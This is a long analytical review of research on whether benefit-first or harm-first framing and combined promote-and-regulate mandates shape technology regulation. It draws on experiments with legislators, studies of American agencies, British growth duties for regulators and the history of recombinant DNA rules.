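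People can express an opinion in a survey without acting on it. Battiston and colleagues offered respondents three real petitions on Change.org, one optimistic, one pessimistic and one balanced. Nearly 43 percent said they intended to sign one, and about 3 percent did. The optimistic statement reduced the share willing to sign by 3 percentage points, mostly by putting people off the pessimistic petition, and the balanced statement reduced it by 3.5 points. The pessimistic statement had raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points, but it had no significant effect on the share willing to sign.

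## Experiments and observations on legislators and officials

In the survey experiments, hearing about benefits barely reduced public demand for regulation, but the same message could still weaken controls if it swayed the much smaller group who draft rules and vote on them. Legislators and agency staff might resist a frame because they hear competing arguments every day. Or they might be easier to sway, since a state legislator votes on many bills in a session and can know little about most of them.

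### Emails to state legislators

The largest test took place in late 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. Each office received one of six emails at random. Two told a story, two offered expert information with a fact sheet, and two served as the control and only described the think tank. One email in each pair was about technological competition and the other was about ethics. According to a summary by Schiff and Schiff, one story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and the other was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December.

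The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control, and stories raised it by 34 percent. The ethics emails drew as much engagement as the competition emails, among both Republicans and Democrats.

A think tank emailed legislators about AI. Its email about competing with China was benefit-first, as is any warning about falling behind rivals, and its email about a wrongful arrest was harm-first. Neither frame was better at getting legislators' attention, even though American officials at the time mostly discussed AI as a matter of innovation.

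Clicks are weak evidence of how a legislator will vote, however, and a member of staff may have done the clicking. Equal numbers of clicks could lead to very different laws, since an office that read about Williams might go on to draft limits on police software, while one that read about China might draft a research subsidy. The gains are also relative to the control group. If 10 in every 100 control offices had engaged (an invented figure), a gain of 34 percent would mean three or four more offices per 100.

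Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more overall, and so did offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. Legislators with no record on an issue have less to defend, so a frame can influence them more. This experiment can't test that, because it measured interest instead of opinion.

### Whether Congress follows the public

Politicians might also pick up their frames from voters. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared 4,895,518 public tweets that used the hashtag #AI with 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. He also collected 5,773 *New York Times* articles as a proxy for the national mood. He used keyword lists to sort the messages into an innovation frame (growth, productivity, new firms), an ethics frame (bias, rights, safety) and a competition frame (mainly with China). A message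 could fall under several frames or none. The method therefore shows which considerations a message mentions, but not which one it puts first.

The table gives the change in Congress's tweets in a week when public tweeting was higher by one standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical fluctuation.

| Tweets about AI | Congress's weekly average | Extra tweets from Congress | Increase | p-value |
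|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation frame | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics frame | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition frame | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

The public and Congress both tweeted more about AI over time, and any two rising trends look related, even if they are unconnected. To guard against this, Schiff first modeled how much Congress would be expected to tweet about AI given its own recent pattern, then checked whether it tweeted more than that in weeks when the public did too. This method can't show whether the public or Congress moved first, because it compares tweets from the same week.

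A second model tests which group's attention comes first. It predicts each group's weekly attention from the previous two weeks of tweets and articles by all three groups. The public led Congress on AI in general and on the innovation frame, meaning that the public's earlier tweets improved the prediction for Congress, but Congress's earlier tweets didn't improve the prediction for the public. The public accounted for about 9 or 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI.

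The public may react to an issue before Congress does without causing Congress to react. For example, if a newspaper exposes a faulty police algorithm, the public might react within hours and members of Congress the following week, even if nobody in Congress has read the public's tweets. Schiff warns that his results can't safely be read as causal.

The finding that the public did not lead Congress on ethics is also weaker than it sounds. Congress sent only about two ethics tweets a week. The p-values imply that the innovation and ethics estimates each have a margin of error of about 0.36 tweets, and they differ by only 0.20, so the data can't establish that Congress responds more to public talk of innovation than to public talk of ethics.

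The trends over the three years are clearer. The share of Congress's AI tweets that mentioned ethics rose from almost none to about half, overtaking the share that mentioned innovation, while the public's share rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. Members of Congress apparently got their interest in the harms of AI from a source other than the public, possibly from experts. Schiff's *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* found that federal AI policy paid striking attention to ethics, but that experts still dominated the proposed solutions despite many calls for public participation.

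### Gains and losses put to politicians

Several teams have given politicians the kind of question that Tversky and Kahneman gave students, in which only the wording changes. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) reports decision experiments with serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. Its supporting materials give results on the disease problem for 154 members of parliament and 1,557 citizens of the same countries. When the programs were worded as lives saved, 41 percent of politicians and 36 percent of citizens chose the gamble. When they were worded as deaths, 80 percent of politicians and 71 percent of citizens did. The wording clearly affected politicians, with a shift of 39 points compared with 35 for citizens. With so few politicians, the difference between the groups could easily be chance.

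The effect was large in Belgium and Canada. Among the 29 Israeli politicians it was only 16 points, too small to distinguish from chance in a group of that size. Varying how accountable the politicians would feel for their choice had no clear effect on how often they gambled.

The same team found that politicians are more attached than citizens to a policy described as the status quo. This finding could matter more for technology rules than the disease problem does. If a government starts with a voluntary code and calls it the established approach, legislators may be slow to replace it, even if they would have chosen a binding law with no policy in place.

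Politicians were also more willing to keep funding a program that had fallen short. In one scenario, a $500 million loan scheme for small businesses had returned less than promised, and officials wanted another $100 million. Of 382 politicians, 84 percent voted for the extension, compared with 71 percent of 4,415 citizens. Sheffer and colleagues describe this as escalating commitment after losses. But politicians' support was slightly lower after a $200 million shortfall than after a $50 million one (81 versus 86 percent), so they may simply like such programs more than citizens do.

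Other studies also find that politicians respond to frames, but they disagree on whether politicians respond as strongly as other people. Linde and Vis, in *Do politicians take risks like the rest of us?*, found that Dutch members of parliament departed from strictly rational choice in the way prospect theory predicts, though somewhat less than other people. Fatas, Neugebauer and Tamborero (2007), in *How politicians make decisions under risk*, concluded from tests on elected politicians that framing effects do not disappear with expertise. In another version of that paper, they add that the politicians still seemed more rational than students. The choice of comparison group may explain part of the disagreement, since Sheffer and colleagues compared politicians with representative samples of adults rather than students.

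Linde and Vis also note that a politician has at least two reference points, the state of the policy and her share of the vote, a complication that laboratory questions avoid. A licensing law that prevents accidents is a gain for public safety, but it may feel like a loss to a legislator whose district depends on the industry. Nobody can predict how a gain or loss frame will affect her without knowing which reference point she has in mind.

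### Public managers and regulators

Unelected agency staff write the details of most risk controls. In *Prospect Theory Goes Public*, Bellé, Belardinelli and Cantarelli (2018) tested biases in decisions about public policy and management. In their first five experiments, the framing of outcomes changed people's decisions.

In experiments with Italian municipal executives, Belardinelli, Bellé and colleagues found that framing affected managers more when they judged past results than when they used performance information to plan. Asking them to justify their decisions did not change this. If rule-writers behave the same way, a benefit-first frame may do more damage when an agency reviews its light rules after five years ("99 in 100 trials passed safely") than when it designs them.

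Cantarelli, Belle and Belardinelli (2020), in *Behavioral Public HR*, found that steps meant to correct biases among public managers and employees eliminated the framing effect. That is encouraging for equivalence frames, since an official can learn to translate one wording into the other. It is less clear that such steps would help with emphasis frames, because an official who has read about both economic growth and accidents still has to decide how much each should count.

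The study closest to risk regulation is Belle, Cantarelli and Cruciani (2025), in *Behavioral Insights for Managing Environmental Decisions*, which tested staff of an environmental protection agency. The staff judged companies that broke environmental rules and companies that followed them. The chance of discovery and the amount of paperwork consistently affected their judgments in both cases, but the relative importance of economic gains and losses reversed between the negative and positive frames. Framing therefore affects what regulators believe about the firms they oversee. The staff did not write or enforce any rules in the experiments.

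An agency's procedures may correct or worsen such biases. In articles summarized by the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center, Susan Dudley and Zhoudan Xie examined five biases that may be common among regulators and asked whether regulatory institutions reinforce or counteract them. They argue that governments should design the setting in which regulators make decisions, which includes the agency's mandate, as deliberately as they design "nudges" for citizens.

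### How officials see AI, and when its regulation turns partisan

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from US counties, cities and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The share who expected AI's long-term impact to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent, and support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 percent. Support rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats.

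ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, so by the second, local officials had seen what the technology could do and read a great deal about its dangers. Their support for rules rose along with their pessimism, as the framing claim would predict, but new evidence would have had the same effect. Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out other influences in the same period.

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, January 2026) reports a survey of state legislators conducted between December 2021 and early 2022. Only 129 of 7,355 replied, and Republicans were overrepresented, so the exact figures may not be reliable. Asked to choose between two statements, 73 percent agreed that AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern, rather than that its benefits are tremendous and its risks manageable. Republicans (70 percent) and Democrats (76 percent) gave similar answers,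 but 67 percent of Democrats favored formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Most of the other Republicans preferred less formal oversight.

Hatz and colleagues likewise found that party affects local officials' policy preferences more than it affects their expectations of AI's impact. This weakens the claim that harm-first framing leads to stricter rules, because legislators can share a concern about harm and still disagree about whether to respond with a law, a code or a disclosure notice.

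Jacobson and colleagues also studied four AI laws that passed in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado, and these show that the choice among harms can matter as much as the choice between harm and benefit. A 2019 Idaho bill on software that courts use to assess defendants before trial originally required proof that the software was free from bias. Opponents denied that racial bias was a problem, or said that the existing bail system was the real injustice. Supporters then argued mainly that nobody could see how the software worked, and dropped the bias requirement. The legislature unanimously passed the remaining transparency rule.

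Both arguments were harm-first, but the second produced a less demanding law. It also had an unusual supporter in the American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail. These companies lose business when courts release defendants without bail. The coalition's director helped draft and amend the bill, and told legislators that transparency was the heart of it, whether or not anyone solved the problem of racial bias.

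The pattern was similar in Illinois, where legislators from both parties backed a 2019 law requiring employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyze their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that required certain employers to report applicants' race, even though the amendment had no enforcement provisions.

The same Colorado legislature passed the two laws a year apart. In 2021 a bill on discrimination in insurers' use of AI passed on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations testified against it or asked for major changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. In 2022 some Republicans supported a stricter bill, which paused purchases of facial recognition by police and schools. Six academics supported that bill, and only two witnesses opposed it, both from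 the security industry. Racial discrimination was the main harm discussed in 2021 but one of several in 2022. Because the framing and the witnesses both changed, we can't tell from this comparison which of them won over the Republicans.

Political control is another possible cause. *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, an analysis of state legislation, found that AI bills were significantly more likely to pass if their sponsor was politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor. A governor's party may also influence how the state describes AI, which would make party a confounder.

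### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have randomly assigned the framing of a regulator's task and then measured the resulting rule. Researchers could do this by recruiting agency staff, dividing them into teams of five and giving every team the same evidence on a new product. A one-page mandate at the front would instruct them to speed up the product's adoption and to protect the public from it. Half the teams would read the adoption instruction first, and the other half would read the protection instruction first. Each team would then draft a rule. Raters who did not know the order would score the drafts separately for binding force, timing, scope, enforcement and oversight funding.

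Adding an industry representative to half the teams, again at random, would separate the effect of the frame from the effect of industry participation, which the Colorado cases could not do. The researchers could then compare the frame's effect in teams with and without a representative.

The difficulty is recruiting enough officials, because each team produces one rule and so counts as one observation. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about 16/d² teams for a good chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. An effect of half a standard deviation would require 64 teams per group, or 640 officials in all. An effect of a quarter would require 256 teams per group, or 2,560 officials. The effects on public support for regulation were small, so the larger number is the safer guess.

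Experiments with real bills would be more realistic, and Zelizer (2018) provides a model. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, he randomly assigned state legislators to receive research on pending proposals to see whether it changed their positions on the bills, an outcome much closer to lawmaking than a click. He told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that he had met about 75 legislators in a Southern state and prepared briefings on 16 bills. A framing version would give every legislator the same facts, with benefits first in some briefings and harms first in others, and would also record amendments and votes.

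However, legislators take cues from better-informed colleagues. If a legislator who had read a benefit-first briefing repeated its emphasis to one who had read a harm-first briefing, the measured difference between them would shrink. Researchers could avoid this by giving every legislator the same frame for a given bill and varying it between bills. But with 16 bills, each group would have only eight, and by the same rule of thumb the frame would have to change the outcome by about 1.4 standard deviations to be detected. A convincing study would need several states or many sessions.

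## Agencies told both to promote and to regulate

Nobody has assigned mandates to regulators at random, but governments have long told some agencies both to promote and to regulate a technology, and others to do only one of these. The US National Institutes of Health, for example, both funded genetic engineering research and oversaw its safety. Comparing the two kinds of agency is a rough substitute for a randomized experiment. It also tests the effect of mandates, which last longer than messages.

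### A comparison of 144 American agencies

The broadest comparison is by Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail*, a dissertation he later turned into a book. He used ratings that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, gave to almost every federal program between 2002 and 2008. OMB examiners worked with each agency to grade its programs on design, planning, management and results. Carrigan used only the results grade, which measured how far a program had met its goals. He averaged each program's grades across years, then averaged the programs within each agency, weighting each program by its cost. An agency with a $900 million program graded 40 and a $100 million program graded 90 would score 45.

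| Type of agency | Number of agencies | Average score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs only regulatory programs | 11 | 63.3 |
| Runs no regulatory programs | 95 | 56.2 |
| Runs both kinds | 38 | 47.9 |

The 106 agencies that did not mix the two kinds averaged 56.9, 9 points above the mixed ones (p = 0.017). The gap was 9.5 points (plus or minus about 7) after Carrigan allowed for each agency's funding and political leaning, and also 9.5 points when he compared agencies only within the same department.

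The ratings favored agencies with conservative missions, perhaps because President George W. Bush's staff ran the program. Carrigan measured agencies' politics with a survey in which academics, journalists and think tank staff placed them on a scale from liberal to conservative. A difference of about two standard deviations, roughly the distance between the Department of Labor and the Department of the Interior, went with an 11-point advantage for the more conservative agency. That advantage is larger than the gap between mixed agencies and the rest, but it could have produced the gap only if mixed agencies were also more liberal, and allowing for politics did not shrink the gap.

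An agency can score well without regulating strictly, because it sets its own goals, with OMB's approval. A regulator that aimed to issue every permit within 60 days could score well while inspecting very little. A review of the book from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the opposite point, that a heavy-handed regulator might score well for efficiently destroying an industry. The scores suggest that mixed agencies do their jobs less well, but don't show whether those agencies' rules cover fewer firms or carry smaller fines.

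"Mixed" is also a broader category than "dual mandate". An agency that enforces rules and also pays for research or collects taxes counts as mixed, even if it doesn't promote the industry it regulates.

Regulatory programs in mixed agencies scored 49.0, while the other programs there scored 48.2. If promotion crowded out regulation, the regulatory programs should have scored lower, so this is evidence against the usual story that an agency neglects safety to help an industry. Regulatory programs in mixed agencies did score 14 points below the 11 agencies that only regulate, but with so few of those agencies, the margin of error is about as large as the gap.

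Carrigan tested whether mixed agencies do worse because their staff are less sure what the agency is for. In surveys of federal employees from 2006 and 2008, 29 percent of staff in mixed agencies strongly agreed that they could see how their own jobs served the agency's aims, compared with 32 percent elsewhere. Allowing for this difference reduced the gap in scores by only 14 percent. Having several kinds of work was not enough to explain the gap either. Agencies that combined direct services to the public with other work scored significantly worse than those that didn't, but agencies that combined grants, loans or research with other work did not.

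Carrigan's later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), offers a better explanation. Agencies with more programs performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances toward the same people or firms. Staff who had to both support and restrain the same people or firms were less sure of the agency's priorities, which helps explain the poor results. An agency that must help airlines grow and also ground their unsafe planes faces this conflict, while one that inspects mines and funds schools does not. This is Carrigan's most relevant finding for technology policy, although it concerns how well agencies perform, not how strictly they regulate.

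### What happened when governments separated the two jobs

In four well-known cases, a government took a promotional job away from a regulator.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging civilian nuclear power and licensing reactors. Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, giving licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and development to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC. The NRC imposed a long list of new safety requirements only after that accident. In 2024 Congress partly reversed the separation by ordering the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation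 would not unnecessarily limit the civilian use of nuclear energy.

Congress changed the mandate of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in October 1996, five months after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida and killed 110 people. The new mandate made safety the highest priority and replaced a duty to promote air commerce with a duty to promote its safety. But it kept an instruction to encourage the development of civil aeronautics, and the legislators who negotiated it wrote that they did not expect the FAA's organization or functions to change. They mainly wanted to address a public perception of conflict between the FAA's two roles. Fatal airline accidents became rarer over the next two decades, as they had for decades before. In 2005, the FAA adopted a rule that expanded its practice of letting manufacturers' employees certify aircraft on its behalf. Two crashes of Boeing's 737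 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and congressional investigators concluded that the FAA had supervised Boeing too weakly.

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Department of the Interior, leased offshore tracts to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated drilling safety. One interior secretary created it in 1982 by administrative order rather than statute, and another dissolved it the same way after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010 and about 4.9 million barrels of oil spilled into the Gulf of Mexico. Revenue collection moved to a separate office in October 2010, and leasing and safety went to separate bureaus a year later.

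Between those two steps, in 2010, the department tightened an important control on drilling by making a voluntary industry standard on safety management compulsory. The standard grew out of talks that MMS began with oil companies in 1991. A single agency still handled both leasing and safety when the rule changed, so the disaster is a more likely cause of the change than the separation. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that restructuring at the new safety bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight.

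Japan made the largest change. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima meltdowns of March 2011, parliament passed a law that replaced the agency in September 2012 with a Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. The law limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of 20 years, and required existing plants to meet new standards. Oversight became stricter. Of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident, only 14 had passed the new reviews and restarted by the end of 2024, and the authority had formally rejected one, its first such refusal. Most of the authority's original staff came from the old agency, which suggests that the same people can enforce much stricter rules under a new law, though having just seen three reactors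 melt down may also have made them stricter. In 2023 parliament moved the limit on reactor lifetimes into a law that the economy ministry administers, and let operators exclude years when a reactor was shut down from the limit.

In three of these four cases, an accident came shortly before the change in mandate, so any stricter regulation that followed may reflect new evidence about the hazard rather than the new mandate. The fourth, the American nuclear split, followed years of public criticism, and the biggest tightening came after a later accident. The FAA case comes closest to isolating the effect of the mandate, because Congress changed the mandate's wording and left the organization alone. It also shows the least sign of stricter oversight, although Congress changed only part of the wording.

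### Was the oil regulator's structure to blame?

Carrigan argues that critics were too quick to blame the spill on how MMS was organized. They said that collecting revenue from oil companies had made the agency reluctant to regulate them. But revenue staff worked mostly in Colorado and offshore staff in Louisiana, and the two groups had different skills and separate computer systems. The department had kept them apart because the previous collector, the US Geological Survey, had neglected royalties in favor of science. MMS had trouble collecting revenue because the two groups had too little contact, and a 2007 review recommended more coordination.

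Leasing and safety shared a division, so the two goals could have conflicted. Carrigan replies that MMS had the same structure from 1982 until 2010, but its priorities changed in the mid-1990s, when politicians and the public began to want more domestic oil. He compares what Congress asked about and funded in the earlier and later years.

| | Earlier years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Times that hearings covered finding or leasing oil areas | 51 | 32 |
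| Times that hearings covered the environment or regulation | 59 | 13 |
| Yearly change in the budget for regulation | −2.1% | +2.3% |
| Yearly change in the budget for leasing and environmental work | −5.8% | +3.7% |
| Yearly change in the budget for assessing oil resources | −7.2% | +3.7% |

The hearing counts include only hearings at which MMS staff testified, in 1982–1993 and 1998–2009, and one hearing can count under several subjects. Offshore regulation was a subject of 21 hearings in the first period and none in the second. The budget figures allow for inflation and cover 1983–1996 and 1996–2009. When Congress cut the division's budget, it cut regulation least, and when it increased the budget, it added least to regulation.

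Other evidence fits the same pattern. In 1995 Congress suspended royalty payments on many deep-water leases in the Gulf. The average depth of oil production there had been increasing by less than four feet a month, and over the next five years it increased by almost 18 feet a month. Also in 1995, a House subcommittee considered abolishing MMS. Two years later the Clinton administration gave the agency an award that praised it for becoming "customer focused". In 2008 President George W. Bush lifted the presidential bans on drilling in most offshore areas, which his father had introduced in 1990 and President Clinton had extended. President Obama announced more offshore exploration a few weeks before the explosion. Opinion polls over these decades also showed voters giving more priority to economic growth and less to environmental protection.

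The agency's structure did not change, so it can't by itself explain a change in priorities, but it might explain why the agency gave way so easily. A separate safety agency would have faced the same Congress and perhaps the same budgets, but its managers would have had no leases to sell. Carrigan has no such agency to compare with MMS, and he doesn't claim that MMS's conflicting goals were harmless. He also doesn't settle whether MMS was lax. The volume of oil spilled had fallen from almost 380,000 barrels in 1965–1970 to about 10,000 in 1992–1997, but he points out that a low number of spills can hide the risk of a rare and enormous one.

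Carrigan's argument counts against blaming the agency's mandate, but framing could still have affected regulation through the politicians who controlled the agency's budget. Presidents and members of Congress were presenting offshore oil mainly as a way to reduce imports, which is benefit-first framing. It is uncertain whether that framing had any effect of its own, because worry about imports would probably have led politicians both to talk this way and to push for more drilling.

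Splitting an agency also has drawbacks. Before 1982 one agency leased offshore tracts and another regulated the drilling on them, and they duplicated some tasks and overlooked others. The government created MMS partly to fix this. *Clarity or collaboration* (Carrigan, 2017) uses a mathematical model to show that combining competing missions can be better than separating them if the tasks need coordination. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) reviews the research on how to organize regulators and also finds a trade-off. An agency with several missions may have unclear goals and less motivated staff, but it can share information more easily. For example, a safety inspector who works beside the people assessing an oil field may learn about a dangerous formation sooner than one in another building. Governments that set up AI institutes face the same trade-off.

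### Growth duties in Britain

Britain has added a benefit to the duties of existing regulators, which is the opposite of splitting agencies. This is close to the informative kind of case in which a body gets a new mission but keeps its members, and no disaster prompted the change.

Section 108 of the Deregulation Act 2015 requires certain regulators to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth". They must also act only when needed, and proportionately. The duty took effect in March 2017 and covers bodies that exist to prevent harm, including the Health and Safety Executive, the Environment Agency and the medicines regulator. In 2024 the government extended it to Ofcom, Ofgem and Ofwat, which regulate communications, energy and water. The requirement to "have regard" to growth is weak, because a regulator can consider growth and still decide that safety matters more.

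The financial regulators have a stronger version. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gave the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority a secondary objective of advancing growth and international competitiveness. They pursue it only as far as is compatible with their main objectives, such as protecting consumers and keeping banks sound. The act also required each regulator to report to the Treasury after one year, and again after two, on how it had advanced the objective.

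The main evaluation of the 2015 duty is the National Audit Office's *Regulating for growth* (2026). The office, which audits government spending for Parliament, surveyed 56 regulators in July and August 2025, and 40 of them (71 percent) said they had done something differently because of the duty.

| What regulators said they had done | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Discussed the duty at board meetings | 60% |
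| Changed governance arrangements | 38% |
| Changed decision criteria or internal reporting | 35% |
| Changed regulatory decisions | 13% |
| Stopped an activity | 8% |

About five of the 56 regulators said the duty had changed a regulatory decision, and about three said it had led them to stop doing something. If adding a benefit to a regulator's mandate quickly weakened controls, we would expect larger numbers after eight years. However, regulators may not notice a gradual shift in their own judgment, or may not want to report one. Some told the auditors that the duty had helped make growth a more prominent consideration in their culture.

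It is also unclear from the answers whether the changed decisions made anyone less safe. Ofgem said the duty had contributed to its decision to speed up £28 billion of investment in electricity transmission, a decision that has little to do with relaxing a safety rule. The National Audit Office did not check how effective the changes were, and it couldn't tell whether the duty had increased growth, because the government had no data. The business department had never required regulators to report on the duty, and only 18 replied when it asked for voluntary reports in 2024. It also had no definitive list of the regulators covered. Of the 62 on the list it did have, ten told the auditors that the duty did not apply to them, and one no longer existed.

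Other figures suggest that official enthusiasm for growth does not reliably reduce regulation. The National Audit Office counted at least ten government initiatives since 2005 to cut the cost of regulation. Between December 2019 and August 2023, the government aimed to keep the total cost to business unchanged, yet new regulations added a net £17 billion a year. Many of these regulations came from government departments, which are not subject to the growth duty. Cost is also a poor measure of strictness, since a badly designed form can cost a firm more than a useful safety check.

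In *Taming Leviathan*, published in October 2026, John Kingman, a former senior Treasury official, and Shriti Vadera, a former minister, argue that this growth happens because ministers are under constant pressure to regulate and the cost falls on businesses, consumers and public services instead of departments' own budgets. If they are right, the pressure to respond to harm can outweigh a growth-first message even in a government that sincerely believes in it.

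The British government began pressing regulators harder in March 2025, when it published a plan to cut the administrative cost of regulation by 25 percent and to make regulators less averse to risk. The second aim comes closer to weakening control. The National Audit Office gives the example of looser affordability tests for mortgages, which would help more people buy homes but lead more of them to lose those homes later. The office found that ministers had not asked departments to state how much risk their regulators should accept. *Regulating for growth* (June 2026), a report by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, similarly found that the Treasury wanted regulators to take more risks but had not told them how to balance growth against their other duties. Without such guidance, each regulator must decide for itself how much protection to give up.

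According to the UK Government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026), published in July, a planned Regulating for Growth Bill would require regulators to actively support growth alongside their core responsibilities. Ministers would issue formal directions on growth to regulators, which would have to report on what they had done. Ministers already review the main regulators' performance twice a year. The government has said that "This legislation is not about deregulation", as quoted in the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *King's Speech 2026 briefing* (2026), and has promised that core duties would still come first.

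If Parliament passes the bill, the change could test the framing claim better than any of the American or Japanese cases, because the same regulators would get a stronger growth duty without a disaster to confuse the comparison. Researchers would need a list of the regulators the duty covers and each one's record of inspections, prosecutions and refused licenses from before the change.

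## Genetic engineering rules since 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and splice it into another, a technique known as recombinant DNA. The first safety rules for it came out of a debate about hazards, and governments later loosened many of them while talking about cures, exports and better crops. This history is a useful test of whether framing affects regulation because it is long and includes several governments that wrote different rules from much the same scientific information.

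### Asilomar and the hazards it considered

In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and several colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumors, to DNA that can multiply inside bacteria. Laboratories usually used the bacterium *E. coli*. Other strains of it live in the human gut, so an escaped microbe might spread. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, to decide how the work could resume.

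The organizers of the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA clearly used harm-first framing. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) later that year, reconstructed the meeting in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). David Baltimore, one of the organizers, told participants at the start that they would weigh risks against benefits, but that discussing the hazards mattered more. The organizers had also asked for the benefits to be played down, though the working group on animal viruses still opened its report with them.

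However, participants considered only a narrow harm, that an engineered microbe might infect a laboratory worker or escape. They left aside deliberate misuse and the ethics of altering human genes. Berg chose the participants, about 90 of them American and the other 60 from 12 countries, and nobody formally represented an organization. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the conference ended. The conference never formally discussed an open letter it received from Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, which argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the technology wisely on their own and that the pause should continue until the public had a say.

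On the last evening a panel of lawyers told the scientists that the public would insist on a say. One suggested in passing that the secretary of labor might end up with final authority over their research. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to show that they could settle the matter themselves. Presenting the hazard as a technical problem may therefore have helped them keep control of the rules.

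Commercial hopes already existed. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that Stanford filed a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and that Berg knew about the plan. Stanford argued that owning a patent would help it ensure that others used the technique safely. The medical press had been promoting the benefits even earlier. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the German and American debates, describes a 1973 magazine article that promised "Brand New Medical Potentials" to readers worried about human genetic engineering.

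Participants at the conference agreed that most experiments could resume under precautions that matched their estimated hazard, and that a few should wait. Only four or five people voted against the final statement. The next day a new NIH committee, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding.

### The American guidelines and their relaxation

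NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to one with airlocks and protective clothing. For many experiments, they also required biological containment, meaning host bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They prohibited some experiments, including any deliberate release into the environment.

The guidelines required precautions to be in place before an experiment began, but they had limited legal force. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, Fredrickson insisted on guidelines instead of laws, partly because guidelines are easier to revise. Scientists who ignored them risked losing their NIH grants. Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research, but none passed. Fredrickson's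 staff had drafted the first and most modest of these bills, mainly to override local rules such as those Cambridge, Massachusetts, was considering for its universities.

The guidelines also left gaps. The National Library of Medicine reports that federal agencies used their other powers to make the few private laboratories comply, but companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly were still submitting large-scale production plans voluntarily in 1980. Yi notes that funded scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules while racing to clone the insulin gene.

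In December 1978, NIH revised the guidelines to ease precautions for experiments with *E. coli* K12, a weakened laboratory strain, and to give universities and research institutes most of the responsibility for interpreting and enforcing the rules. The revision also suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them, which reversed the burden of proof. Further revisions followed from 1980. LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the NIH committee, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that by about 1982 little of the oversight remained, and local institutions handled it.

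### New evidence or commercial interest?

Fredrickson and many of the scientists involved attribute the relaxation of the rules to new evidence. The historian of science Susan Wright disagrees, arguing in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016) that Britain and the United States settled the issue through the influence of governments, companies, scientists and parts of the public rather than by resolving the technical problems. On her account, scientists remained uncertain about the hazards throughout, so the data alone could not determine the right policy. Industry wanted freedom to develop products, and both governments feared losing to foreign competitors.

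One of the two main sources of evidence was a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, where specialists in infectious disease and molecular biologists discussed whether inserted DNA could make K12 dangerous. To cause an epidemic, K12 would have to survive in the gut, attach to its wall, resist the body's defenses and spread from person to person. It had lost several of these abilities during decades in the laboratory, and one inserted piece of DNA was very unlikely to restore them all. Sherwood Gorbach, who chaired the workshop, wrote to Fredrickson that participants agreed inserted DNA could not turn K12 into an epidemic pathogen.

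That is a narrower finding than "the research is safe". A bacterium that cannot start an epidemic might still harm a technician who swallows it, for example by making a hormone in her gut, or might pass its new DNA to a hardier strain. The Falmouth findings also made these outcomes look less likely, since K12 survives poorly, but did not rule them out.

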